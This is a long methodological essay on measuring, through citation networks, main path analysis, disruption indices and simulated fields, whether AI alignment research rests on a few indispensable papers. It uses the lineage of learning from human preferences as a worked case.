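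The two percentages can't both be right if "above the 75th percentile" means a quarter of the authors. A quarter would be about 454 people, and 60% of them would be 272, but 10% of all authors is only 181. Most authors probably tie at zero, leaving fewer than a quarter above the cutoff. Co-authors are all linked directly to one another, so someone with only one paper in the corpus never lies on a shortest path between others. An author also needs at least two papers to have different affiliations on them. Some of the overlap between the two groups therefore follows from the definitions, and a fairer comparison would include only authors with two or more papers.

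The students had considered analysing citations but decided against it because they could not find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also thought a citation is much more ambiguous than a public decision to write a paper together, and they were more interested in collaboration than influence.

Commenters mostly objected to the sample, which the students had compiled by hand from landmark papers, reading lists and searches. One said that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. He estimated that adding the papers listed by similar organisations would bring in 400 to 500, many of them missing from the sample. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list their universities as their affiliations, which could make universities look more central than they are. Another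 commenter said the sample reflected one community's canon, and noted that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone had around 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how well research on AI safety connects with research on AI ethics, which covers topics such as fairness and accountability. They used a much larger sample, 6,442 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, ranked them by number of co-authors, and calculated how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers pass through the top-ranked authors.

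The observed figures appear to show extreme concentration, but Roytburg and Miller also computed them for two null models. One shuffles the safety and ethics labels among authors and leaves the network intact. The other rewires the links at random while keeping each author's number of co-authors the same.

| Network | Paths through the top 1% of authors | Paths through the top 5% of authors |
|---|---|---|
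| Observed | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Links rewired | 38.3% | 77.0% |

About 46 people make up the top 1%, and they lie on 58% of the paths between the two communities. But they would lie on nearly 53% even if the labels meant nothing, so most of the concentration belongs to the network as a whole and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. The rewired network shows that a good part of it arises just because some authors have many more co-authors than others. (The paper's abstract attributes the figure for the top 5% to papers, but the calculation ranks authors.)

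Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections as unusually fragile, but their null models don't support this. When they removed the 200 authors with the most co-authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. The share fell slightly more with shuffled labels, to 47.5%, and it fell to 18.3% in the rewired network.

A citation study of alignment should print the null value beside every concentration figure. The finding that 5% of papers carry 88% of the connections is weaker evidence for the concentrated account than it seems, because chance would produce 77%.

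### Separating idea hubs from tools and surveys

If a few documents receive far more citations than Price's rule and their age would predict, they may just describe tools. Chu and Evans report that the same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and it describes a method for measuring the amount of protein in a sample. Kim, Adolph and colleagues dropped one exceptionally cited paper from their mathematics and computer science data because it distorted the trend. That paper introduced a software package for genetic analysis.

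Sorting the hubs by document type is a quick first step, but many alignment papers contain both a concept and a benchmark, or both a theory and a training method. To find out what later authors took from such a paper, the analyst has to read the sentences that cite it:

1. List the 20 or 30 documents with the most citations from within the corpus.
2. Draw a random sample of perhaps 100 citing documents for each, or use all of them if there are fewer.
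3. Find every sentence that cites the hub, and read the surrounding paragraph.
4. Label the citation as an idea if the author adopts, extends, tests or disputes a claim or method, as use if the author runs the tool or data, and as background if the hub only appears in passing.
5. Have a second person label a portion independently, and report how often the two agree.
6. Recompute the concentration measures using only the idea citations.

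In the ten-paper example, suppose paper 1 is a benchmark and seven of its eight citations are for using it rather than for its ideas. Removing those seven leaves nine idea citations in the network. Paper 1's share falls from 50% to 11%, and paper 6 becomes the most cited, with four of the nine (44%). The Gini coefficient falls from 0.68 to 0.57, so citations are still concentrated.

Borderline cases need a rule before labelling starts. One option is to count a citation as use if the citing paper's argument would still hold with a different tool of the same kind. There will also be sampling error, so if 20 of 100 sampled citations are for an idea, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%.

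Language models can do some of the work of classifying citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label citations in 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning. Its labels agreed moderately well with the majority label from three human annotators, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By the model's labels, 60% of the human authors' citations were mentions, 21% were supporting and 19% were contrasting.

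So most citations in such papers are weak evidence that one paper builds on another. Works that authors merely mentioned averaged 670 citations, compared with 322 for those they contrasted with their own, so raw counts may exaggerate the influence of the most famous papers. However, Liu and colleagues' labels can't replace the ones above, because their "supporting" category covers evidence, findings and methods. It would include both a paper that adopts an idea and one that borrows a technique.

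### Citations chosen by language models

Authors increasingly use language models to draft literature reviews, which could make citations more concentrated even if the field still depends on the same work. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) reports an earlier finding that ChatGPT favours highly cited, older publications from well-known journals. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments in which models also favoured highly cited work but preferred more recent papers.

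Liu and colleagues directly compared the papers that models cite with those that human authors cite. They removed nearly 64,000 passages containing citations from papers released after the models' training data ended, then had six models fill each gap, citing as many real papers as the original passage had. The papers the models chose were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors chose. The models also wrote fewer critical citations, and when a human author had cited a paper to disagree with it, they often turned the sentence into an endorsement.

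Liu and colleagues had to leave out the models' references that did not exist or could not be identified. For one model, they could match only 39.5% of references to a database, compared with 86.7% for the humans. If the missing references were mostly to obscure papers, the comparison would exaggerate the models' preference for famous ones. But this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the model with the highest match rate, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 81.9%, also had one of the strongest preferences, at about 4.5 times the human level.

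The models in that experiment had to cite from memory, which favors famous papers. A model with a search tool can find less famous ones. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would solve the problem. They chose 120 papers on one machine-learning technique, each with between 50 and 500 citations, and showed a model 30 at a time. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years, and hid the citation counts and venues. The model then wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten of the papers.

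Across 11 models, the top tenth of papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. The most cited papers were largely the same for models from different companies, and even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess over chance. Eight human experts completed 53 of the same tasks, and the top tenth received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly what chance would produce for that smaller set. One expert did 41 of the 53, so this is limited evidence about how experts generally choose.

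This experiment shows that models agree on what to cite, but not that they choose papers because they are well cited, since the models had no access to citation counts. They may have learned researchers' past preferences from their training data, or they may all favor a certain kind of abstract. In either case, citations would concentrate on the same few papers if many authors relied on models.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect in alignment, where automated researchers already write papers with their own reference lists. An analyst could look for it by choosing a fixed set of papers published before 2022 and comparing how later documents from each year divide their citations among them, sampling the same number of citations from each year so that growth in the literature doesn't affect the result. If concentration rose sharply after authors began using language models, but the labelled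 sample shows no matching rise in idea citations, the extra concentration reflects how people write papers more than which papers the field needs.

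## Tracing lines of descent between ideas

Labelling citations shows what later authors took from a hub. It does not show the order in which ideas developed, or whether later work could have arrived by another route. Main path analysis looks for that order. A main path is the chain of citations crossed by the most routes from a field's earliest papers to its latest. Hummon and Doreian (1989), in *Connectivity in a Citation Network*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

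1. Turn every citation round, so that each link runs forward in time from the cited work to the citing work.
2. Find the starting papers, which cite nothing in the network, and the end papers, which nothing in the network cites.
3. For each link, count the routes from any start to any end that cross it.
4. Begin at the start with the most routes, and keep following the link with the highest count until you reach an end.

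Hummon and Doreian proposed three ways of counting, two of which involve listing every route. In *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*, Batagelj showed that such a list can grow exponentially with the number of papers. He added the simpler count in step 3 and a shortcut for computing it, which multiplies the number of routes that reach the paper at the beginning of a link by the number that lead on from the paper at its end.

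In this example, six invented papers, A through F, are published in alphabetical order. A and B lead to C, which leads to D and E. B also leads directly to E, and D and E both lead to F.

| Link | Routes reaching its beginning | Routes leading on from its end | Routes through the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C to D | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C to E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
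| D to F | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E to F | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The five routes are A–C–D–F, A–C–E–F, B–C–D–F, B–C–E–F and B–E–F. Three start at B and two at A, so the main path starts at B. It continues to C because two routes use the link from B to C and only one uses the link from B to E. Two routes go from C to D and two from C to E, so the path splits, passes through both D and E, and ends at F.

### The DNA papers

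Hummon and Doreian tried the method on 40 milestones in the history of DNA research. All three ways of counting gave the same ten-paper path, which runs from Friedrich Miescher's work on nucleic acid, through Watson and Crick's 1953 paper, to Nirenberg and Matthaei's work of 1961–62. They also traced paths from each of the other papers with outgoing links, and all but four joined this one.

As confirmation, they pointed out that the seven milestones with the highest weights in an earlier study all lay on the path. But those weights came from counting ties in the citation network, so the check is not independent. The choice of papers is a bigger problem for comparing the concentrated and diffuse accounts. The milestones came from Isaac Asimov's *The Genetic Code*, and a historian's list of milestones leaves out most of the modest work that other routes might have run through.

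The path also missed people who clearly mattered. Maurice Wilkins shared a Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick for X-ray work that they relied on, but his paper cited no other milestone and so lay just off the path. Pauling and Corey's proposal of a helical structure for protein chains also lay just off the path. Mendel's work on heredity was in a separate fragment, connected to only one later paper. Hummon and Doreian suggest that new methods and concepts may often end up just off the main path. In alignment, an idea imported from another field could easily be missed in the same way.

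### The removal test

An analyst can measure how much a network depends on one paper by deleting it and counting the routes that disappear. A paper's removal share is the fraction of the network's routes that pass through it. Four of the five routes in the example pass through C, so its removal share is 80%, and deleting it leaves only B–E–F. B and E have removal shares of 60%, and A and D have 40%.

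After deleting a paper, the analyst should keep the original starts and ends. If paper D cites only paper C, deleting C leaves D with no references. A program that then treats D as a new start will add a route from D to F that did not exist before. The test resembles betweenness, but it counts every route, not only the shortest ones.

A high removal share cannot show that the field needed the paper. If another group was three months from publishing the same result as C, C's removal share would still be 80%, although the field would have lost only three months without C. The network records only what people cited after C appeared, not what they would have done without it. Publication dates can help a little, since several similar papers within a few months suggest that many people could have had the idea, at least if the groups were not in contact.

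The test can also understate dependence, because it treats routes as alternatives. E cites both B and C, so the route B–E–F survives when C is deleted, but E may have required a result from each.

Dense citation within a group distorts the count further. If a group writes ten papers and each cites all the earlier ones, there are 2^8 = 256 routes from the first paper to the last. Ten papers by unconnected authors, each citing only the one before, give a single route. In a field made up of these two sets of papers, the group's series would have 99.6% of the routes. Merging a series into one node removes this effect. Another option is to count the start-end pairs that a deletion disconnects completely. Deleting C separates A from F but leaves B connected to F, so it breaks one of the two pairs.

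### Why a single spine proves nothing

The standard method of main path analysis extracts a path from any network with at least one citation. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, found main paths in artificial lattices and random networks, where no paper had influenced another. These paths ran close to the straight line between the first point and the last. In more than twenty networks built from real data, the main paths differed little from the chain with the most links, which is much simpler to compute. They also concluded that any single path is seriously misleading, because it leaves out many papers that are about as important as those on it.

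A long, continuous spine may even fit the diffuse account better, since people who extend one another's work in small steps will also produce one. *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) reports the expectation that any self-contained field will have at least one main path. *Social networks as normal science* found six main paths in the specialty of social network analysis, the most important of which spans all 12 volumes of the journal *Social Networks*. It described the paths as incremental and compared them to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", meaning research within an accepted framework.

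One remedy is to extract several paths under different rules. Instead of following the highest count at each step, one can choose the whole chain with the highest total. In the example, A–C–E–F and B–C–E–F then tie at 7, and D drops out. When Batagelj compared the two rules on papers about self-organising maps, a type of neural network, the paths coincided for part of their length and then diverged. Price and Evans recommend listing every paper on any of the longest chains. In the example, the longest chains are four routes of three links each, and together they contain all six papers, so the method does not identify a smaller group of leading papers.

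The analyst can run a second check by reshuffling the citations. In the six-paper example, only four arrangements preserve every paper's number of references and citations without letting a paper cite a later one. In all four, C lies on four of the five routes. Its 80% therefore depends only on how many papers it cites and how many cite it, not on which ones. A real network has far more arrangements, so the analyst would sample perhaps a thousand and look for papers whose removal shares are well above the range expected by chance.

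She should also report the share of routes that include none of the spine's papers except the first and last. In the example, if B–C–E–F is the spine, this share is zero. If the concentrated account is right, this share should be well below that of the reshuffled networks. If a third of the routes avoid the spine in both the real network and the reshuffled ones, the spine is not evidence that the field depended on it.

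### Main paths and disruption

Cheng and Ma applied main path analysis to scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, and stated their finding in the title of their paper, *Papers on the Main Paths are Associated with Lower Disruption in Scientometrics* (ISSI, *Proceedings 20th International Conference on Scientometrics & Informetrics*, 2025).

The six-paper example makes this result less surprising. With B set aside as a start, C has the highest removal share of the four papers dated between A and F. Its CD index is 0, because D cites C but not B, while E cites both. D scores 0.5 and E scores 1. Papers with many references and many citations tend to have many routes through them, and long reference lists also lower disruption scores. The association could therefore arise partly from the length of reference lists.

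*Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) provides similar evidence. It covers 53.8 million publications from 1955 to 2017 and measures how connected each paper's references are to one another through chains of citation. Papers with less connected references tended to be more disruptive, even after controlling for impact and novelty, and the association grew stronger over time.

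This complicates the search for foundational papers in alignment. The concentrated account seems to predict both a few highly disruptive papers and a few papers that most citation paths pass through, but these may be different papers. An analyst who accepts either kind as confirmation is too likely to find it, so she needs to decide in advance which kind counts.

### One alignment lineage: learning from human preferences

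Learning from human preferences is a good test case because its history is short and well documented. People compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training the system further.

The usual history begins with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents in video games and robot simulations by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the technique to text. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models to write summaries, and the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make models follow instructions.

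Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the technique at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) replaced the human judgements of harmfulness with those of a model that followed written principles. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trained the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

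Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of an earlier system, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), which learned from an expert's preferences between demonstrated behaviours. The formula that turns two reward scores into a probability of preference comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In a parallel line of work, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings.

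Later papers cite all of these papers, but for different reasons. Hummon and Doreian mention self-citation, negative citation, window dressing and flattery as reasons not to take citations at face value. In the table, a link is real use if the citing paper took a method, formula or result from the cited one. This category includes both the "idea" and "use" labels for hubs. A link is courtesy if the citation gives credit or places the paper among similar work.

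| Citing paper | Cited paper | What the citation is for | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano 2017 | Akrour 2012 | Basic approach | Real use |
| Christiano 2017 | Bradley and Terry 1952 | Preference formula | Real use |
| Ziegler 2019 | Christiano 2017 | Learning a reward from comparisons | Real use |
| Stiennon 2020 | Ziegler 2019 | Training set-up for language models | Real use |
| Stiennon 2020 | Böhm 2019 | Learned reward for summaries | Real use |
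| Ouyang 2022 | Stiennon 2020 | Training procedure | Real use |
| Ouyang 2022 | Christiano 2017 | Credit for the technique | Courtesy |
| Bai 2022, *Helpful and Harmless* | Stiennon 2020 | Training procedure | Real use |
| Bai 2022, *Constitutional AI* | Bai 2022, *Helpful and Harmless* | Set-up and human data on helpfulness | Real use |
| Bai 2022, *Constitutional AI* | Ouyang 2022 | Comparison with similar work | Courtesy |
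| Rafailov 2023 | Ziegler 2019 | The training objective, which it solves differently | Real use |
| Rafailov 2023 | Bradley and Terry 1952 | Preference formula | Real use |
| Rafailov 2023 | Bai 2022, *Constitutional AI* | Example of feedback from a model | Courtesy |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, InstructGPT's method descends from Christiano and colleagues' work, but through the summarisation paper, so InstructGPT's direct citation of Christiano and colleagues adds little.

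The labels change the lineage from a chain to a fork. The usual history is a chain of six papers: Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang, *Constitutional AI* and Rafailov. Each cites nearly all the earlier ones. If each cited all of them, there would be 16 routes from first to last, and the chain with the highest total count would include all six papers in order of date, with a total of 28 against 22 for the best chain that skips a paper. Main path analysis would therefore reproduce the usual history, although two of its five links are courtesy citations. If we keep only the citations that reflect real use, the lineage forks at Ziegler and colleagues' paper. One branch leads through summarisation to InstructGPT and constitutional AI, and the other goes straight to direct preference optimisation.

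The ten links of real use form nine routes from the three roots (Akrour, Bradley and Terry, and Böhm) to the three end papers (Ouyang, *Constitutional AI* and Rafailov). Christiano, Ziegler and Stiennon are each on six of the nine routes, a removal share of 67%. If the corpus contained only the seven papers in the usual history and its Anthropic branch, three routes would remain, all passing through Christiano and Ziegler. Leaving out the roots would therefore raise the removal shares of these two papers to 100%.

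The shares also fall as she finds more roots. Rafailov and colleagues took part of their derivation from earlier work on reinforcement learning, and including one such paper would add a tenth route and lower all three shares to 60%. Yet the extra root hardly makes their paper less dependent on Ziegler's, since they needed both the objective and the mathematics for solving it.

Böhm's and Ziegler's papers both appeared in September 2019, and the InstructGPT and *Helpful and Harmless* papers came out within six weeks of each other in 2022. This timing suggests that more than one group could by then have supplied the missing steps. The second pair is weaker evidence, because Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic and also co-wrote *Helpful and Harmless*.

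The same few people recur throughout. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper and the three OpenAI papers that followed it, so much of the main line of citations up to 2022 is a group citing its own earlier work. The link to Rafailov and colleagues is better evidence that the idea had spread, because they were at Stanford and none of them had worked on the 2017 paper. On this evidence, the early lineage depended more clearly on a small group of people than on any one paper, which is closer to the Newton hypothesis than to the concentrated account.

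A chain of citations can continue after the original idea has dropped out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to reason largely through rewards for correct answers. Its training algorithm comes from the company's *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which cites InstructGPT when it introduces the older algorithm that it modifies. Citations therefore connect Christiano and colleagues to *DeepSeek-R1*. But in the reasoning stage, the rewards came from automatic checks, not from a model of human preferences, so the citations there trace optimisation methods. A later stage of training did use preference models, for general questions, so the model draws on both the methods and the original idea.

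The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 continue the line of descent more directly, since nearly all their proposals on power seeking used preference optimisation. The minimum of five references per paper will probably produce courtesy citations, so anyone who adds these papers to a citation network should check whether the agents used the works they cited.

### Ideas that travel without citations

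A reference list cannot show everything that shaped this lineage. Christiano had been writing blog posts since 2014 about training agents on a human overseer's approval, and people who worked with him would not have needed to read a paper to learn what he thought. Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment researchers also exchange ideas through talks, semi-public notes and instant messages, because these are faster than papers. Staff who move between companies take unpublished results and knowledge of what failed with them.

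Author lists can reveal some of this movement. The analyst can record whether the papers at either end of a link share an author, and whether anyone on the later paper had worked with the earlier team. Jan Leike, for example, was at DeepMind when he co-wrote the 2017 paper and at OpenAI when he co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Such a record shows only that people had the chance to pass on an idea.

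Text similarity can suggest where else to look:

1. Convert every paper and post into a list of numbers with a language model, as Kirchner and colleagues did.
2. For each document, find the most similar earlier documents that it does not cite, directly or through another paper.
3. Measure how often equally close pairs occur among documents on the same topic from the same week, when neither author is likely to have read the other.
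4. Read the pairs that remain, and look for a shared argument or an unusual term.

The third step matters because two authors may sound alike simply from working on the same problem. Suppose 8% of uncited pairs published at least six months apart pass the similarity threshold, compared with 6% of pairs published in the same week. Transmission could then explain at most about two percentage points, and a source that both authors read could account for those too.

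The choice of language model also matters. Kirchner and colleagues' map showed no sharp boundary between papers and forum posts, and position partly followed date. But the map used SPECTER, which was trained to give similar numbers to papers that cite each other, so it is not an independent check on citations. *Citation importance-aware document representation learning for large-scale science mapping* (Liang, van Eck and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that accounts for how important each citation is. That may improve maps of a field, but a model trained only on text is a better choice for finding influences that nobody cited.

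Interviews can test the candidates. *Citation Analysis as a Method of Historical Research into Science* describes how the study behind the DNA network compared two diagrams, one drawn from Asimov's account of who built on whom and the other from the papers' references. An analyst of alignment research could make the same comparison, using histories that participants wrote before they saw her graph. A link found only in the histories may be an influence that the papers didn't cite, and one found only in the references may be a courtesy citation.

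The comparison is worth making even when a main path looks convincing. *Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016) calls such a path an "algorithmic construct" that needs validation. Its example is a retracted paper that lay on a main path and received 16 citations from other papers on that path, 13 of them in the years after the retraction.

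In the interviews, the analyst should ask where an idea came from before she names the suspected source, since naming it first can easily create a false memory. She should talk to people at both ends of each suspected link and ask for dated drafts, slides or messages, because authors may sincerely remember an idea as their own when a colleague's notes show that they heard it in a talk the year before.

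## Testing whether the measures can tell the two accounts apart

Audits, reshuffled networks and interviews can catch errors in a citation network. They cannot show whether the measures would come out differently if the other account of alignment were true. To find that out, an analyst has to try the measures on fields where she already knows the answer. The study would have five steps:

1. Write down what each account predicts, with numbers, and register the predictions publicly.
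2. Simulate two fields, one where a few papers make the rest possible and one where many small steps add up.
3. Check which measures separate the two simulated fields.
4. Try those measures on real fields whose history is well known.
5. Score alignment, using every defensible combination of settings.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

The predictions in the opening section's table are too vague to be proved wrong, since "a few papers" could mean three or thirty. A testable version might be that deleting the five papers with the largest removal shares disconnects at least 60% of the network's start-end pairs, and that fewer than 5% of reshuffled networks lose as many. A result below 30% would support the diffuse account, and anything in between would support neither. The analyst can adjust these cut-offs after the simulations, but she has to fix them before she sees any scores for alignment.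 Doing so would greatly weaken Larrègue and Gingras's complaint that people trust the index when it suits their prior beliefs.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes a plan of this kind for studying how alignment researchers report their work. Navaie registered it on the Open Science Framework, a public site that stores study plans. Two people will code a random sample of at least 30 papers for five yes-or-no markers, such as whether a paper reports worst-case results. The papers will come from four areas: learning from human feedback, safety evaluation (including red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), interpretability and robustness. The plan also fixes what evidence the coders may use and how to calculate the margins of error, and Navaie promises to log any deviations.

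So far Navaie has reported only a pilot of ten papers, coded by one person. None of the ten cited an independent check of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that do runs up to 28%, and Navaie concludes that such checks can't be common. But other groups usually replicate a paper after it comes out, so the paper itself can rarely cite the replication, and registering the definition of a check in advance doesn't fix that.

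Two features of the plan would cause problems in a citation study. Its pilot papers will go into the full sample, so up to a third of the results will be known before the main coding starts. A citation analyst can avoid this by practising on simulated fields. The plan's four areas also leave out the conceptual work posted on forums, which matters most to the concentrated account.

Registration can't erase what the analyst already knows, and anyone familiar with alignment could name its famous papers. A colleague can reduce this problem by replacing titles and authors with random codes until the settings are final.

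### Two simulated fields

Petersen and colleagues have published rules for growing artificial citation networks. A batch of new papers appears each year, and each paper fills its reference list in three steps:

1. It cites one earlier paper. The chance of choosing a given paper is proportional to its citations plus six, multiplied by a factor that lets new literature crowd out old.
2. It copies a random number of that paper's references, which may be zero.
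3. It repeats both steps until the list is full.

No paper in these simulated networks is more innovative than any other. Yet when reference lists grew by 1.8% a year, as they have in real science, the average CD index fell about as far and as fast as in the real literature. When every paper had 25 references, the average rose. A later version, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, compared ten networks with this growth and ten without, and again attributed the trend entirely to longer reference lists. A falling or rising average therefore can't be used to tell the two accounts apart.

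Both simulated fields use these citation rules. The program must also keep a separate, hidden record of dependence, which lists the earlier papers that each paper *needed*. In the concentrated field, five papers each open a branch of research, and no other paper in a branch can appear until its opening paper has. In the diffuse field, each new paper needs any three results from a large pool, so losing one result makes almost no difference. Authors in both fields cite a paper they needed with some fixed probability, perhaps 0.7, and choose their other references by Petersen and colleagues' rules.

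That probability is the most important setting. If it is zero, citations carry no information about dependence, so no measure can tell the two accounts apart. The simulations would show how high it has to be before any measure can, and the analyst could compare that threshold with the share of real citations that her readers label as ideas.

The five founding papers will also collect more citations than the top papers in the diffuse field, so a measure could separate the fields only by detecting larger hubs. To rule this out, the analyst should strengthen cumulative advantage in the diffuse field until its top papers have the same share of citations as the founding papers. A measure that still separates the fields is responding to something other than popularity. A third simulated field, whose hubs are interchangeable tools, would test whether sorting hubs by type works.

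The simulated fields should also be about as small and incomplete as alignment. Petersen and colleagues simulated 150 years of publishing, with the number of papers growing by 3.3% a year. A field that starts with 100 papers a year and grows by 20% a year, the shallow review team's estimate for alignment, produces about 4,000 papers in 12 years. Chance affects results more in networks this small, so the analyst would need perhaps a thousand simulated fields of each kind. She would then give them the same flaws as real data by deleting references, dropping forum posts, separating preprints from their published versions and cutting off recent citations.

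### How much a pattern should count

The simulations would give two numbers for each registered pattern: how often it appears in the concentrated fields and how often in the diffuse ones. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.6. Someone who began by thinking the two accounts equally likely, and then found the pattern in alignment, should raise the probability of the concentrated account to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

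The pattern is common under the concentrated account and nearly as common under the diffuse one. The table shows how the probability of the concentrated account changes as the pattern becomes rarer in diffuse fields, again starting with the two accounts equally likely.

| Probability if concentrated | Probability if diffuse | Concentrated account, if the pattern appears | Concentrated account, if it does not |
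|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |

In the first row, failing to find the pattern would change her mind more than finding it would. She would need eleven independent patterns of that strength to pass 95%. Disruption scores, concentration and main paths are not independent because they all come from the same citations, so multiplying their probabilities would make her far too confident. Counting how often a simulated field shows all the patterns together is safer.

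### Fields whose history is known

These probabilities depend on how accurate the simulations are, so the next step is to try the measures on real fields. Most existing tests check whether a measure ranks prize-winning papers highly, but even that can mislead. Kim and colleagues computed the CD index for 302 Nobel-winning papers, then reshuffled the citations. After the reshuffling, an even larger share of the Nobel papers scored in the top tenth. Their high scores therefore come largely from how many references and citations they have, rather than from which papers later authors chose to cite.

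*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) reports a better result for the index, using a 2019 survey in which researchers named papers they considered disruptive and papers they considered developing. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21, which put them in the top 1% of all papers, and the developing ones averaged -0.011. A randomly chosen disruptive paper would outscore a randomly chosen developing one 83% of the time. This comparison is more relevant than Nobel papers against ordinary ones, because experts thought the papers in both groups were worth naming. But the team that ran the survey was also the first to apply the index to papers, and showing how much of the 83% comes from reference and citation counts would require a shuffled network.

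None of these tests classifies a whole field. To do that, the analyst needs some fields that clearly depended on a few papers and others that clearly did not. Research on copper-oxide superconductors, which grew out of a 1986 paper by Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, may belong to the first group. The treatment of childhood leukaemia may belong to the second, because survival rose over decades as doctors ran many trials of drug combinations. Historians who have worked from letters and notebooks should classify the fields without seeing the citation data. Otherwise a field may count as concentrated only because a few of its papers are famous.

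An analyst who knows there are two fields of each kind has a one in six chance of sorting all four correctly by guessing. With five of each, the chance is one in 252. She should score each field using only the citations that existed about 12 years after it began, because a measure that needs 40 years of data to sort fields correctly can't help with alignment yet.

### Scoring alignment under every defensible setting

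Multiverse analysis means running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting all the results. Leibel and Bornmann did this for team size and disruption. They ran 320 versions, combining five thresholds for the index, four citation windows, and four yes-or-no choices about whether to control for citation counts, control for reference counts, exclude extreme papers, and compare authors only with themselves.

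The method also shows which analytical choices affect the result. Comparing papers by the same author moved the result towards an advantage for small teams, and controlling for citation counts moved it about two-thirds as far in the other direction. Controlling for reference counts hardly changed it.

Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the versions they could argue against, keeping only those that compared authors with themselves, controlled for citation counts and used a window of at least ten years. Larger teams had significantly lower disruption scores in 58 of the 60 remaining versions and significantly higher scores in none. But the effect was tiny, with a team of seven scoring on average about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30% of a standard deviation. They concluded that small and large teams contribute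 about equally.

Agreement among 58 of 60 versions does not make the finding 97% likely to be true, because all 60 used the same sample, drawn from the 2% of publications whose references the database had fully indexed, and all assumed that the index is valid. None of the original 320 versions equalised reference lists across team sizes, the step that led Huang and Xie to the opposite conclusion, so the multiverse analysis can't show how that step affects the result.

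An alignment study would have to vary at least the following:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Documents | Papers, forum posts, or both |
| Boundary of the field | Hand-picked documents only, or with a classifier's additions |
| Minimum number of references | One or five |
| Citation window | Two or five years |
| Disruption measure | CD index, no-k variant or 1D |
| Citing documents | Alignment only, or all |
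| References to general machine learning | Keep or exclude |
| Twin papers and linked series | Separate or merged |
| Citations counted | All, or only those for ideas |
| Reshuffling | Across the whole corpus, or within each research agenda |

These options give 2,304 combinations, though some make little sense. For example, a minimum of five references would remove many of the posts that the analyst had decided to include. The citation window is harder to choose. Leibel and Bornmann rejected five years as too short, but in October 2026 a ten-year window would leave only alignment papers published before late 2016.

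To avoid relying on argument alone to shorten the list, the analyst can first run every version on the simulated fields and discard those that fail to separate the concentrated field from the diffuse one. She would then run the remaining versions on alignment and report what share of them meet each registered prediction, by how much, and which choice changes the result most.

### From heavily cited to indispensable

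Even if alignment's citations run through the same five papers in nearly every version, that would not show that the field needed those papers. On 11 November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting independently announced the same new particle, now called the J/psi meson. Both papers are landmarks, but physicists would still have learned of the particle that day if only one team had found it.

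Nobody knows how common this is. Kim and colleagues checked 80 possible twins by hand and found 34 in which the authors acknowledged someone else's independent discovery. But the 80 were chosen as likely twins, so the rate for physics as a whole must be much lower.

If many people worked on a question for years and only one paper answered it, that paper was probably hard to replace. The absence of a twin is weaker evidence in early alignment, which had few researchers and so few potential rivals. Some rivals also go unseen, because a group that finds its result in someone else's preprint may abandon its own paper.

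Abandoned drafts, rejected submissions, grant applications and dated notes can reveal some of these rivals. Where no records survive, the analyst can ask researchers separately how long it would have taken someone else to publish a paper's main result without it. She should include both famous and modest papers. She should also ask for an estimate in months, since a paper that saved the field ten years matters much more than one that saved it ten weeks.

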